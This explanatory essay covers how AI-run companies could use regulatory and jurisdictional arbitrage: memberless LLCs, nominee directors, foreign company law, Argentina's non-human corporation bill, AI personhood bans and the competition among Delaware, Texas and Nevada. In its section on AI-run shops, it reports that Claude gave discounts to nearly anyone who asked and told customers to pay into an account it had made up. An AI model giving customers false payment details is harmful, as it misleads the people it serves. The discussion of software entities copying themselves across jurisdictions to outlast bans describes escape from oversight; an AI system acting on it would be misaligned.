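# Jurisdictional and Regulatory Arbitrage by AI-Run Entities

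## What ties a company to a jurisdiction

A company is formed under the law of one country or state but usually has to follow rules from several. Its owners choose where to register it, where to run it from, where to keep its money, where to hire and whom to sell to, and each choice affects which rules apply. Jurisdictional arbitrage means making these choices to get lighter rules. The practice is much older than AI. American companies incorporate in Delaware and do business elsewhere, shipowners register ships in countries the ships seldom visit, and multinationals book profits in small island tax havens. AI systems can now make many of the decisions that managers used to make, and it is easier to move software across borders than to move managers.

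### Arbitrage, evasion and relocation

Jurisdictional arbitrage is a form of regulatory arbitrage. The usual starting point for both is Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), a Texas Law Review article that defines regulatory arbitrage as shaping a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and how regulators treat it. The parties get nearly the same deal with a smaller regulatory burden. In one of the article's examples, small Roman landowners sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no tax, then kept farming the same land under a landlord's protection. The emperor Valens outlawed this practice in 368.

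In Fleischer's account, a gap arises when two regimes treat the same transaction differently, when one regime treats two transactions with identical cash flows differently, or when the treatment changes over time. Choosing a jurisdiction exploits the first kind. If a French manufacturer leases an aircraft to an American airline for 99 years, the manufacturer may count as the owner in France, where tax law follows formal title, while the airline may count as the owner in the United States, where tax law follows economic substance. Both can then deduct depreciation on the same plane. Fleischer considers incorporating in Delaware while operating elsewhere a common example of this kind of arbitrage.

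Evasion breaks a law, typically through a false statement or a concealed fact, such as unreported income. It can be hard to tell in advance what counts as evasion, as the American stock-option scandal showed. In Fleischer's illustration, a board grants options in March, when the share price is $150, but the company dates them to January, when the price was $100, and reports them as if they carried no built-in gain. Fleischer supposes that company lawyers thought this was legitimate planning, but prosecutors indicted several companies and executives over the practice.

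An arrangement can also fail without anyone committing an offence. Canada, Australia and Germany, among others, have general anti-avoidance rules that let the authorities recalculate the tax and withdraw the benefit. Partly for such reasons, Fleischer's description of arbitrage as "perfectly legal" has drawn criticism. Partnoy's *The Law of Two Prices* (2019, *Georgetown Law Journal*, vol. 107) examines why price gaps persist between differently regulated versions of the same thing. In the abstract, Partnoy urges scholars to drop the phrase "perfectly legal" and to ask, among other things, whether the decision-makers reasonably believed that their transaction deserved the favourable treatment. When an AI system has made the decision, it is unclear whose belief would count.

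Ordinary relocation differs from arbitrage in how much of the business changes. Arbitrage needs what Fleischer calls close substitutes, meaning that the new arrangement must be similar enough to the old one that the regulatory saving exceeds whatever the parties lose by switching. For example, a foreign investor can avoid the 30% American withholding tax on dividends by giving up the shares and taking a bank contract that pays the same amounts. The investor then pays the bank a fee, runs the risk that the bank fails, and has no vote at shareholder meetings, so the contract is not a substitute for an investor who wanted the vote. By the same test, a firm that moves its factory, workforce and managers abroad is relocating, even if its motive is lighter rules, because it has changed its business and not just its legal description. The test is less clear for a firm that is mostly software, since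 moving it may change very little.

### The connecting factors

A connecting factor is a fact that ties a company to a legal system. Different branches of law use different factors, so a company can switch to another country's company law and remain subject to the same labour law.

The place of registration usually determines which country's company law applies, which covers how owners appoint directors, what directors owe to shareholders, and what the company must file. Some countries, including the United States, also use the place of incorporation to decide which companies to treat as domestic for tax. Many others use the place of management, where the people in charge actually make the main decisions, and tax a company there even if it is registered elsewhere. Some countries also use the place of management to decide which company law applies.

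A company's assets are subject to the property law of the place where they are located, and the courts there can seize them. In *Algorithmic Entities*, an article about legal entities controlled by software, LoPucki (2018) therefore treats a company as subject in practice to any government in whose territory it has property or operations, regardless of its legal paperwork.

A company with staff is subject to labour law, normally that of the country where they habitually work, and owes payroll taxes and social insurance contributions. A lasting office can also make part of the company's profit taxable in the country where the office is. A company can weaken the tie created by its staff without moving anybody, by arranging for them to count as non-employees. The essay *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* gives Uber and other platforms as examples.

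The location of the computers a company uses is a weaker tie. Data protection rules and export controls on advanced technology may apply where the machines are. Under many tax treaties, a server at a company's own disposal can count as a taxable place of business, but rented space on someone else's server generally does not.

Customers are the factor a company can least do without. Consumer law (refunds, unfair terms, advertising) tends to apply where the consumer is. Licensing for activities such as lending, insurance, medicine and gambling tends to depend on where the activity takes place or where the people it serves are, although countries draw that line differently. A company may still be able to weaken the tie by rewriting its terms. The same essay cites Facebook, which changed its terms and conditions to reduce the exposure of its users' data to strict European privacy law, though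 the users themselves had not moved.

### Incorporation or real seat

Countries that follow the incorporation approach apply the company law of the place of registration, wherever the business is. In the United States, under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among the company, its shareholders, directors and officers. The usual reason, which a California court gave in *Vaughn v. LJ International* (2009), is that a company could face conflicting demands if several states regulated those relations at once.

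Under the real seat approach, a company is subject to the company law of the place from which its managers actually run it. If a company registers abroad but keeps its head office at home, the home country may refuse to recognise it or may treat it as unincorporated, and the owners can then lose their protection from the firm's debts. LoPucki found several European countries still applying some form of this approach in 2018, though European Union law had by then removed much of its effect. Other jurisdictions fall between this approach and one based on the place of registration. California applies parts of its own company law to outside corporations whose business is mainly Californian, and India does something similar for foreign companies in which Indian investors hold at least half.

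LoPucki argues that a company's "internal affairs" affect outsiders, despite what the phrase suggests, and the examples are persuasive. In many European countries, the law of the place of incorporation decides whether an injured person can recover money from the company's owners. It can also determine whether employees take part in governing the firm. The same law sets who may form a company, what they must disclose about themselves, and whether a human must hold any office in it, all of which affects police, creditors and tax officials elsewhere.

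### Degrees of AI control

An entity is AI-run if AI systems make its business decisions, whether or not humans own it or sign for it. Often a human director will approve the contracts the system has chosen, keeping the legal power to refuse but not using it in practice. In many other firms, AI only advises. A model recommends a price or a supplier, and a manager weighs the recommendation and may reject it. Such a firm is not AI-run in any useful sense.

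LoPucki reserves the term "algorithmic entity" for the extreme case, in which an algorithm makes the entity's decisions without human participation and whoever wrote it can no longer modify it. Some legal scholars think a company without any members could take this form under existing American statutes.

Companies already hire nominee directors, who lend their names and act on instructions. One standard contract that LoPucki quotes binds the director to act only on the shareholder's written orders. An outsider cannot tell from such a director's signature whether the director is acting for a human owner or for a program. The two cases differ in whether anyone can overrule the program, and a public register does not record that.

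AI control also makes one connecting factor, the place of management, harder to apply, because it is based on where people meet and make decisions. If a model running in one country makes the decisions and a director in another signs them, a court could plausibly choose either country, or wherever the people who can change the model live. If there are no such people, the test may not identify any place. The incorporation approach avoids this problem because it depends on an entry in a register. It therefore provides more legal certainty for AI-run entities, but it lets whoever sets them up choose the law.

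### Three things that can move

LoPucki distinguishes between moving an algorithmic entity's algorithms, moving its assets and operations, and moving its registration. The distinction also works for AI-run entities generally, because each part moves at a different speed and moving it lets the entity escape a different kind of control.

Algorithms move by being copied. A program can run from a foreign server, keep backups in several countries and have its components in different places at once. LoPucki acknowledges that governments might still manage to regulate programs directly but assumes for the sake of argument that they will not, so the article offers no evidence on that point.

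Assets and operations are harder to move, and while they remain in a country, its government has leverage. It can apply its rules to conduct abroad and enforce them against local property, or it can make compliance a condition of doing business in the country. LoPucki observes that governments seldom use this power to impose their own company law. American states, for example, ask an outside corporation to identify itself, name a local agent who can receive lawsuits, and pay a fee.

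A company can change where it is registered without moving anything else. It can form a second company abroad and sell its assets to it or merge into it. Where both legal systems allow, it can convert directly into a foreign company and remain the same legal person. Delaware and Nevada also let a non-American entity exist under their law and its original law at the same time, which gives it a quick way out if the original country turns hostile. To see how common such exits are, LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States: the Cayman Islands, the Ras Al Khaimah free zone in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, China, Germany, Japan, India and Switzerland. Six offered at least one route in and one route out, while China and Japan offered none. The eight were chosen for their variety, so they cannot support a worldwide percentage, but they show that changing registration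 is an ordinary legal service in very different systems.

### Two readings of competition

If companies can leave, governments have a reason to compete for them, and some economists see benefits in that competition. Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) imagined households choosing among many towns, each with its own mix of taxes and services. By moving, households reveal what they want, and towns that offer a poor bargain lose residents. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, in *The Power to Tax* (1980), modelled government as a body that raises as much revenue as it can, and argued that the threat of departure restrains it where elections may not. Erin O'Hara and Larry Ribstein, quoted in Beylin (2020), extended the reasoning to law, arguing that when people can choose their legal regime, inefficient regimes end up governing fewer people and transactions.

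The opposing account holds that competition for registrations weakens rules that protect people who have no say in where a company registers. LoPucki argues that companies would prefer no regulation, so governments that sell registrations will gradually move towards providing none. Fleischer also objects that tax-driven choices are inefficient. A firm may choose Bermuda over Delaware to save tax even though Delaware's company law would suit it better. The firm then bears extra costs, and the tax burden shifts to businesses less able to plan around taxes.

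Much of the disagreement is about whom a lighter rule harms. Shareholders can read a company's charter before they invest and pay less for shares with weak rights, so competition over shareholder rules has some chance of rewarding good ones. But people injured by the company never agreed to its place of registration. Tiebout assumed that one town's services neither help nor harm another town, and this assumption fails when a company registers in one country and does its damage in another. His model therefore supports competition over rules that affect only people who agreed to them, but gives very little support to competition over other rules.

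### Lawful everywhere, supervised nowhere

A hypothetical firm makes small loans to shopkeepers over the internet. An AI system decides who gets a loan and at what rate. The firm has ties to three countries with different lending laws.

| Country | The firm's ties | When a lender needs a licence | What officials check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Registration, one hired director | When it lends to residents of A | Annual filing and fee |
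| B | Two technicians, rented servers, a bank account | When it lends to residents of B | Employment contracts, payroll and local tax |
| C | All the borrowers | When it has an office in C | Contract terms and advertising |

The firm files its papers in A, pays its technicians and taxes properly in B, and uses fair contracts in C. It breaks no law, but it needs no lending licence in any of the three countries, so no financial regulator checks whether it can survive a wave of defaults or whether its model rejects sound borrowers for bad reasons. A firm can meet every duty each country imposes and still be unsupervised, because supervision requires at least one authority with the duty and the power to examine the lending business itself.

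None of the three licensing rules has to be a mistake. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, argues that inconsistency between regimes is not in itself a problem, since regimes may classify the same thing differently. In the example, A and B protect their own residents, and C may have written its law when lenders needed branches. The problem comes from how the three rules combine, which no legislature considered.

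C could close the gap by requiring a licence from anyone who lends to its residents, as many real countries do for many financial services. The firm would then have to apply or break the law. But the firm has no office, staff or bank account in C, so C would need help from A or B to collect a fine.

A firm with human managers could use the same gap, but regulators could at least try to find and question whoever set its lending policy. At the AI-run firm, they would find only a director in A who signed what the system produced and two technicians in B who kept it running.

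## How software can run a company under existing law

The lending firm in the last example had a director who signed whatever its AI system decided. Company law in some places may not require even such a director. A program that controls a company can use the company's rights to sign contracts and own buildings, which the program cannot do in its own name.

### Bayern's memberless company

The best-known proposal relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form. An LLC's owners, known as members, write most of its internal rules themselves in a private contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that an LLC could carry on with no members at all while software made its decisions. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, later defended the idea in *Are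 Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), which breaks the procedure into four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular program determines.
3. The founder transfers the program's hardware, and any intellectual property rights over it, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members left.

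The second step works because an agreement can refer to almost anything that a court could verify. Two people can agree to a payment that depends on tomorrow's rainfall, and a company's agreement can likewise adopt a program's output as the company's own act. The program need not be intelligent. Bayern's examples include an online broker of computing power and an escrow agent.

The founder's withdrawal is the contested step. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. This rule is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. Bayern concludes that the founder can therefore waive it in the operating agreement, but acknowledged in 2014 that the omission may have been an oversight. New York's statute explicitly lets the operating agreement replace its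 180-day limit for memberless LLCs, as Bayern, Burri and colleagues note in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*.

If this works, the memberless entity can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. It remains subject to ordinary regulation, and the state can still move to dissolve it. The program would need some way to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, but Bayern thinks keeping one on retainer would be enough. An LLC protects its members from the company's debts, but it does not protect the designer or anyone else from liability for negligently releasing a dangerous system.

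A founder who withdraws also gives up the profits, so the structure suits people with an aim other than profit. Bayern suggests a network of vending machines that sells at cost. Bayern and colleagues imagine a digital archive whose founder trusts software more than future trustees.

### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer argued in the *Nevada Law Journal* in 2019 that American courts would not let software run an LLC that has no members. One of his arguments is that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that another section of the same statute sets out when a memberless LLC continues. Virginia allows an LLC to begin without members and sets no default deadline for finding one. Bayern's argument is stronger,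 because it is hard to see why a definition that does not end a memberless company in its first 180 days should end it on day 181.

The statutes allow a company to be without members for a time, but it is less clear that they allow this permanently. Legislators had ordinary situations in mind, such as "shelf" companies that lawyers register in advance for a later buyer, or a family company whose last parent has died and whose children have not yet joined. Bayern accepts that these differ from a company run indefinitely by software. A judge who cared about purpose could hold that an operating agreement may lengthen the gap but cannot make it endless. However, the official comment to the 2013 revision of the uniform act describes every ground for dissolution in the relevant section as a default rule, except dissolution by a court or the state. The text therefore supports Bayern's reading, though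 the purpose of the statutes leaves room for doubt.

Bayern also points out that a dissolved company continues to exist during a winding-up period, which can last years, and that a program could control the company during that time. This reply is weak because a company in winding-up exists to settle its affairs and cannot simply carry on an ordinary business.

More broadly, Scherer objects that the result is absurd and that courts would find a way to avoid it. Bayern answers by asking how the question would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and sue. They have suffered no obvious legal wrong, and it is unclear who should get the house if the court dissolves the LLC. Bayern adds that single-owner companies also once looked like an abuse of a loophole.

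The example is persuasive about neighbours but much less so about governments, because a state official seeking dissolution would not have to show a personal injury. Bayern accepts that such a case is possible. The 2019 essay cites no judgment on a company of this kind, so both Bayern and Scherer are predicting what judges would do.

Bayern needs only one state to accept his argument, because of the internal affairs doctrine. LoPucki, who regards such companies as dangerous, argues that if ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities, an entity that copies itself into all ten can expect to survive in one. One is only an average, and if the ten decisions were independent, there would still be about a 35% chance that all ten jurisdictions adopted the ban. The chance would be higher if governments copied one another.

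### Owners and directors in name only

Even if courts rejected memberless companies altogether, software could still run many other companies. In Bayern's first alternative, two LLCs are each other's only member, so each has the member that the statute requires and neither has a human member. Delaware's corporation statute prevents a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, because managers could use those shares to entrench themselves, but LLC statutes typically contain no such rule.

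A company can also keep human members who have no practical power to intervene. Bayern's extreme example is a company with 1,000 scattered members, where any change needs 990 votes and 20 members have taken a small payment to vote against everything. In a more realistic version, four supporters of the project can interfere with the program only by unanimous consent. A lone founder who stays on as the sole member, by contrast, can normally rewrite the agreement at any time and take the company's money.

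Bayern had thought software could not run a corporation, because a corporation's board must consist of natural persons. LoPucki disagreed, since Delaware's statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the certificate of incorporation. To test this, LoPucki filed a certificate for BA 230 Corporation that replaced the board with an LLC, and Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. The charter is useful evidence that the arrangement is valid, but weaker evidence than a court decision would be.

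### Eight jurisdictions outside the United States

In a 2018 survey, LoPucki asked whether algorithms could control companies in eight other jurisdictions. The survey also covered changes of registration. The table gives the form that LoPucki found most hospitable in each jurisdiction.

| Jurisdiction and form | Human role required in 2018 | Could two companies own each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Yes |
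| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company | None | Only a weak prohibition |
| United Kingdom company | One director | No |
| China LLC | One director and one supervisor | Yes |
| Germany GmbH | One director | Yes |
| Japan LLC | One representative | Yes |
| India limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | Yes |
| Switzerland LLC | One managing director | No |

All eight jurisdictions required a company to have a member or shareholder when it was formed, which rules out Bayern's simplest design, but all of them allowed that member or shareholder to be an artificial entity. In five (China, Germany, Japan, India and Switzerland), an artificial entity in control had to designate humans to act for it. LoPucki counts the United Kingdom separately because it required only one human director, whom corporate directors could outvote.

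The human's duties matter more than how many humans the law requires. An Indian designated partner must make the required filings and is liable for certain penalties, but the statute gives that person no independent say over the business. LoPucki reads the German and Japanese roles in much the same way, since whoever controls the company can generally replace the human at will. Swiss law is stricter because it gives managing directors a duty of overall management that they cannot delegate, so a director who merely signed what a program produced would breach that duty. China relied on a separate supervisor with a three-year term.

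Bayern and colleagues state that the member of a GmbH, the German limited company, must be a natural person. LoPucki says it need not be, and he is right, because German corporate groups routinely own subsidiaries that are GmbHs. The German debate on memberless companies is still useful. Max Hachenburg argued in 1915 that a GmbH could survive indefinitely after losing its members. Most German commentators now accept such a company only for a transitional period before dissolution. One of their reasons is that it has no body capable of making decisions. Bayern and colleagues observe that this reason is much weaker if software can make them.

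The survey is now partly out of date. China's revised company law, in force since July 2024, lets a small LLC operate without a supervisor if all its shareholders agree, which removes the safeguard that had set China apart. In November 2025, the United Kingdom began requiring directors to verify their identity, which makes it harder to register a fictitious director but does not require a real one to exercise any judgment.

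### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government has proposed a bill that would expressly allow what Bayern derived from gaps in American statutes. It would replace the company law in force since 1972, according to Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026). Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June 2026. The bill would create a type of entity that Stanciuc calls the non-human corporation in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). AI agents or robots could run the entity, which could sign contracts and hold assets and would not need human shareholders.

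The most autonomous version is modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose governance rules run as programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. According to legal analyses that Stanciuc cites, even this version needs two human roles. A legal representative must act for the entity whenever the law requires a person's signature, and a promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. On that description, the promoter would not obviously be liable for a loan the company took out five years later.

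Critics raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and job losses. Sturzenegger answered that there was no reason to expect these companies to be less safe than others, as Ybarra reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). But the government made a concession. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person, as iProfesional reported on 19 August 2026 in *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026).

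iProfesional adds that the original text did not specify a responsible human, which sits awkwardly with Stanciuc's account. The two may be describing different duties. Someone who signs deeds, or who answers for the company's launch debts, is not thereby responsible for what its AI system decides later.

The announced change may also be weaker than it sounds. Bullrich spoke of concrete human control, but also said that the management body should include at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems. A legal person can be another company, and software might run that company too. At the time of the announcement, the wording was not final, and the full Senate was not due to take up the bill before the second week of September.

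### Laws for blockchain organisations

A few American states had already given software a role in company governance. Bayern cites a 2018 Vermont statute that allows an LLC to arrange its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". In 2021, Wyoming passed a law that let a DAO register as an LLC and describe itself as algorithmically managed, provided that its underlying programs could still be updated. Under a 2022 amendment, the DAO's members manage it, either alone or together with its programs.

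The Marshall Islands passed its own DAO law in 2022 and offers registration to groups whose members live elsewhere. These laws mainly serve groups of people who vote with digital tokens and use software to carry out the result. An AI system that chose the company's strategy itself would be a different arrangement, but the same legal form might allow it.

### Bans on AI personhood

Other American states have instead moved to deny AI legal personhood. In 2022, Idaho prohibited granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and features of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. Tennessee legislators have considered a bill to exclude AI from that state's definition of a person.

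A ban of this kind has very little effect on a company that AI merely runs. In Bayern's design, the legal person is the LLC, which has that status because it is an LLC. The program has no rights of its own for the state to withhold. The ban also would not affect a conventional company whose human director approves whatever a model recommends.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood and prevent them from owning property. It would also bar them from serving as directors, officers or managers of a company, and a Missouri bill has similar aims. Such a ban would stop a company from naming a model as its chief executive. It is less certain to stop Bayern's LLC, because that company's operating agreement adopts a program's output without appointing the program to any post. A court could treat the program as a manager in substance, but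 it would have to look beyond the company's documents.

The Ohio bill would also make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes. In an ordinary business, that is someone who can pay damages. In a memberless entity, the founder has transferred the program to the company, so the company itself is the owner, and an injured person could recover only from the company's assets.

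A company could also avoid an Ohio ban on AI managers by registering in a state that permits them, since the choice of managers is arguably an internal affair. A rule tied to business done in Ohio would be harder to avoid. For example, Ohio could require anyone who lends money there to name a human with the power to overrule the lending system.

### Businesses that AI already runs

The best-documented AI-run businesses are small shops. Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, working with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with suppliers and customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

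Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had largely stopped the losses, and that the project had expanded to New York and London. Claude also made legal mistakes in this second phase. It was ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. It also proposed hiring a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. In both cases Claude had overlooked a rule rather than tried to get around it.

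In 2026, Andon Labs went further and put an AI agent in charge of a street-front shop in San Francisco, with human staff. None of these businesses was a memberless entity. Each was backed by an existing company whose human owners could overrule the AI or close the business, so a ban on AI personhood would not have affected any of them.

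## Choosing where to incorporate in the United States

An American company can register in any state, wherever its offices and customers are. Companies have chosen their state of registration this way for more than a century, and most large ones have chosen Delaware. Founders who registered elsewhere to escape an Ohio ban on AI managers would be doing the same.

### What Delaware offers and earns

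The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* counts 2.29 million registered entities, about twice the state's population. They include over two thirds of the Fortune 500. Few of them do much business there. The Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company disputes without a jury, is a large part of the attraction. Their past decisions cover so many situations that a lawyer drafting a merger can usually find out how they treated a similar clause. Delaware's statutes also let founders rewrite many of a company's internal rules, and the registry can process almost any filing within 30 minutes.

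In fiscal year 2025, corporations paid Delaware $1.32 billion in franchise tax, an annual charge for being registered there that does not depend on profit. Partnerships and LLCs paid another $522 million (DEFAC 2026), and filing fees brought in $171 million. Together these payments made up about 30% of Delaware's general revenue, or roughly $1,900 per resident. The tax on profits from business done in Delaware brought in far less, $371 million after refunds (DEFAC 2026).

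### What the choice leaves untouched

Suppose a Delaware corporation runs a chemical plant in Louisiana and sells to customers in Illinois. If it moved its registration to Nevada, it would still need Louisiana's environmental permits, and Louisiana prosecutors could still charge it for crimes at the plant. Labour law would still apply to its workers there as it does to any other employer's. Illinois would still tax a share of its profits based on its sales in Illinois, and its federal tax is the same whichever state it registers in.

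State taxes on profits depend mainly on where a company does business, so a company that moves only its registration to Texas gains little from the state's lack of a corporate income tax. Even lawyers are sometimes unclear about this. Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues' *Is "DExit" real?* and Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later* both list the lack of that tax among the reasons to incorporate in Texas.

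A company's legal home affects more than disputes between directors and shareholders, although Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar wrote in 2002 that it affects those disputes "and nothing else". LoPucki's examples show that it can also affect disclosure rules and injured people's claims. In addition, generally only courts in the state of incorporation can dissolve a corporation. Louisiana could fine the chemical company, seize its plant and stop it from doing business there, but it could not end the company's legal existence.

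### Four ways to change registration

The main ways to change registration without moving staff or property differ in their costs and conditions:

- **Asset sale.** The company forms a second company in the new state, sells everything to it and dissolves. This works between almost any two legal forms and may leave no public record of the transfer. But the sale can trigger taxes, and some contracts cannot be transferred without the other party's consent.
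- **Merger.** The company merges into a new company registered in the destination state. The law of both states must allow the merger, as the law of nearly every American state does.
- **Conversion.** The company files to become a company of the new state and remains the same legal person, so it has nothing to transfer. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, converted from a Delaware to a Texas corporation in December 2025.
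- **Domestication with dual domicile.** Delaware and Nevada offer this only to companies from outside the United States. Under Delaware's version, the company can later give up either of its two legal homes.

None of the eight foreign jurisdictions in LoPucki's 2018 survey offered dual domicile. Six allowed both entry and exit, five of them by merger or conversion. One of those five, the United Kingdom, has since left the European scheme on which its cross-border mergers relied. In the sixth, Ras Al Khaimah, the only route was an asset sale, which moves a company's property to a different legal person. LoPucki inferred that this route was lawful because no rule prohibited it.

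Shareholders can be a bigger obstacle than the statutes, because a listed company's board normally needs their approval to move and they sometimes refuse. *DExit Trends* (Jetley and Mulford) reports that Archer Aviation's proposal to leave Delaware for Texas won 31% support in June 2026. ("DExit" is the press's name for departures from Delaware.) Delaware's judges are less of an obstacle. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the state's Supreme Court deferred to directors who wanted to move TripAdvisor to Nevada, because any personal benefit to them from Nevada's lighter liability rules was too speculative.

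A memberless entity would have no shareholders who must approve a move. If its operating agreement allowed, its program could convert it into another state's LLC as soon as its home state proposed an unfavorable rule.

### Which way competition pushes

William Cary, a former chairman of the federal securities regulator, started the modern debate with *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). He argued that managers choose where a company incorporates, so a state that depends on registration income will write laws that managers like. Other states must then relax their own laws or lose companies. He called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

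Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that managers who chose bad law would harm themselves. Investors would offer less for the shares, making it more expensive for the company to raise money, and a buyer could take the company over cheaply and replace the managers. Roberta Romano extended this argument in *The Genius of American Corporate Law* (1993). Romano argued that Delaware's dependence on registration income reassures investors because it gives the state good reason to keep its law attractive to them.

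Lucian Bebchuk took a middle position in 1992. On routine matters, such as how a company calls a meeting, managers gain nothing from a bad rule, so competition among states should work well. Bebchuk expected it to fail where a rule moves large sums from public shareholders to managers or a controlling owner. Suppose a rule costs shareholders $100 million and gives $5 million to a manager who owns 1% of the shares. The manager's shares lose $1 million, leaving the manager $4 million ahead. Bebchuk and Allen Ferrell argued in 1999 that states had raced to protect managers from takeovers, the kind of failure this reasoning predicts.

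Kahan and Kamar doubted that states were competing for incorporations at all. In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), they argued that states other than Delaware earned little from registrations and made no serious effort to attract public companies.

LoPucki, who expects the race to end in no regulation, adds that competition protects this outcome from voters, because companies could leave any state whose voters restored a strict rule. Romano accepted that companies could leave, writing that all fifty states and the District of Columbia would have to adopt a company law for it to be truly mandatory.

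### Delaware's Senate Bill 21

These theories have faced a new test since January 2024, when the Court of Chancery cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. The court held that Musk, with 21.9% of the shares, had controlled the negotiations over his pay. Tesla moved to Texas that June, and Musk urged other companies to avoid Delaware. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, but by then the legislature had changed the law.

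Delaware judges normally defer to directors, but when a company makes a deal with a shareholder who controls it, they ask whether both the price and the process were entirely fair. Cases under this test often survive early attempts to dismiss them. After a 2024 ruling, controllers could avoid the test only by getting approval from both an independent committee of directors and the other shareholders. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which the governor signed in March 2025, requires only one of these approvals, unless the controller is buying out the other shareholders completely. It also generally requires at least a third of the votes before someone counts as a controller, so Musk's 21.9% stake in Tesla would have fallen short.

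The Delaware Supreme Court upheld these changes on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*. Clearway had bought an asset related to an Idaho wind project from its majority owner for $117 million. A committee of directors had approved the deal, but the other shareholders had not voted on it. A shareholder, Thomas Rutledge, sued, claiming that Clearway had overpaid and that the legislature could not take away the Court of Chancery's power to grant a remedy. The Supreme Court held that Chancery still hears such claims and decides whether a company has used a safeguard properly, while the legislature may set the standard Chancery applies. The court also allowed the new rules to apply to earlier deals, except those already in court by mid-February 2025. It did not rule on another part of SB 21, which limits shareholders' access to company records.

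### Texas and Nevada

Texas opened a specialist business court in September 2024 and rewrote parts of its company law the following year. Senate Bill 29 lets a corporation require shareholders to own up to 3% of it before they can sue on its behalf. A 3% stake in Tesla was worth about $17 billion when the company left Delaware. The law also excludes most emails and text messages from the records shareholders can request. Nevada's 2025 law protects directors from liability except for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Hoggatt and colleagues consider this protection broader than what Delaware or Texas gives.

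Lower fees are a weaker reason to move. Jetley and Mulford's *DExit* quotes TripAdvisor's estimate that it would pay Nevada $1,725 a year instead of roughly $250,725 in Delaware franchise tax, a tiny saving for a company of that size. Departing companies also said they wanted fewer lawsuits and more predictable rules.

Bebchuk's theory fits these events best. All three states relaxed rules in areas where controlling owners and public shareholders have opposing interests, and the companies that left often had a controlling owner. Jetley and Mulford found that ten of the 16 large companies that left Delaware between January 2024 and June 2025 had one shareholder with about a third or more of the votes. Revell (2026) reports in *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas* that the move passed with 97% support. But Michael Dell held 78% of the votes, so the result is weak evidence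 of what other investors wanted.

Some evidence also supports Winter and Romano. ArcBest, a trucking company whose largest shareholder had only 15% of the votes, won 63% approval for its move to Texas. Its investors may have accepted weaker rights in exchange for fewer lawsuits. Kahan and Kamar's description no longer fits, since Texas and Nevada are now competing. A single registration still earns Nevada very little, however. LoPucki's prediction goes beyond the evidence so far. A controller of a Delaware company who uses neither safeguard must still show that the deal was fair, and directors of Nevada companies remain liable for fraud.

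Texas may also change direction. Its voters elected a Democratic governor in November 2026, and *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a Bloomberg column published in Newsday, predicted that technology executives who favour insider control would lose influence. This is one columnist's forecast, and a governor cannot repeal a statute alone.

### Departures and new formations

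It is easy to find figures showing that companies are abandoning Delaware and figures showing that they are flocking to it.

| Measure | Period | Result for Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Departures of listed companies worth at least $250 million | January 2024 to 1 July 2026 | 33 left, five arrived |
| New corporations | 2025 | 74,716, up from 58,313 in 2024 |
| Share of stock-market launches (companies worth over $250 million) | First half of 2026 | 87% by number, 7% by value |

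The departures and stock-market figures come from Jetley and Mulford, and the count of new corporations comes from the Delaware Division of Corporations. Twelve of the 33 companies left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada. The outflow is new, since only one company of that size left in 2022 and 2023 combined.

The Corporate Census, a database of about 100 million company formations, confirms the rise in new corporations. Verstein, in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*, reports that about 30% more corporations were formed in Delaware in 2025 than in 2024, based on data through October, while the national total stayed flat. The cause is unclear. The rise began before the legislature announced SB 21, so it cannot simply be attributed to the new law.

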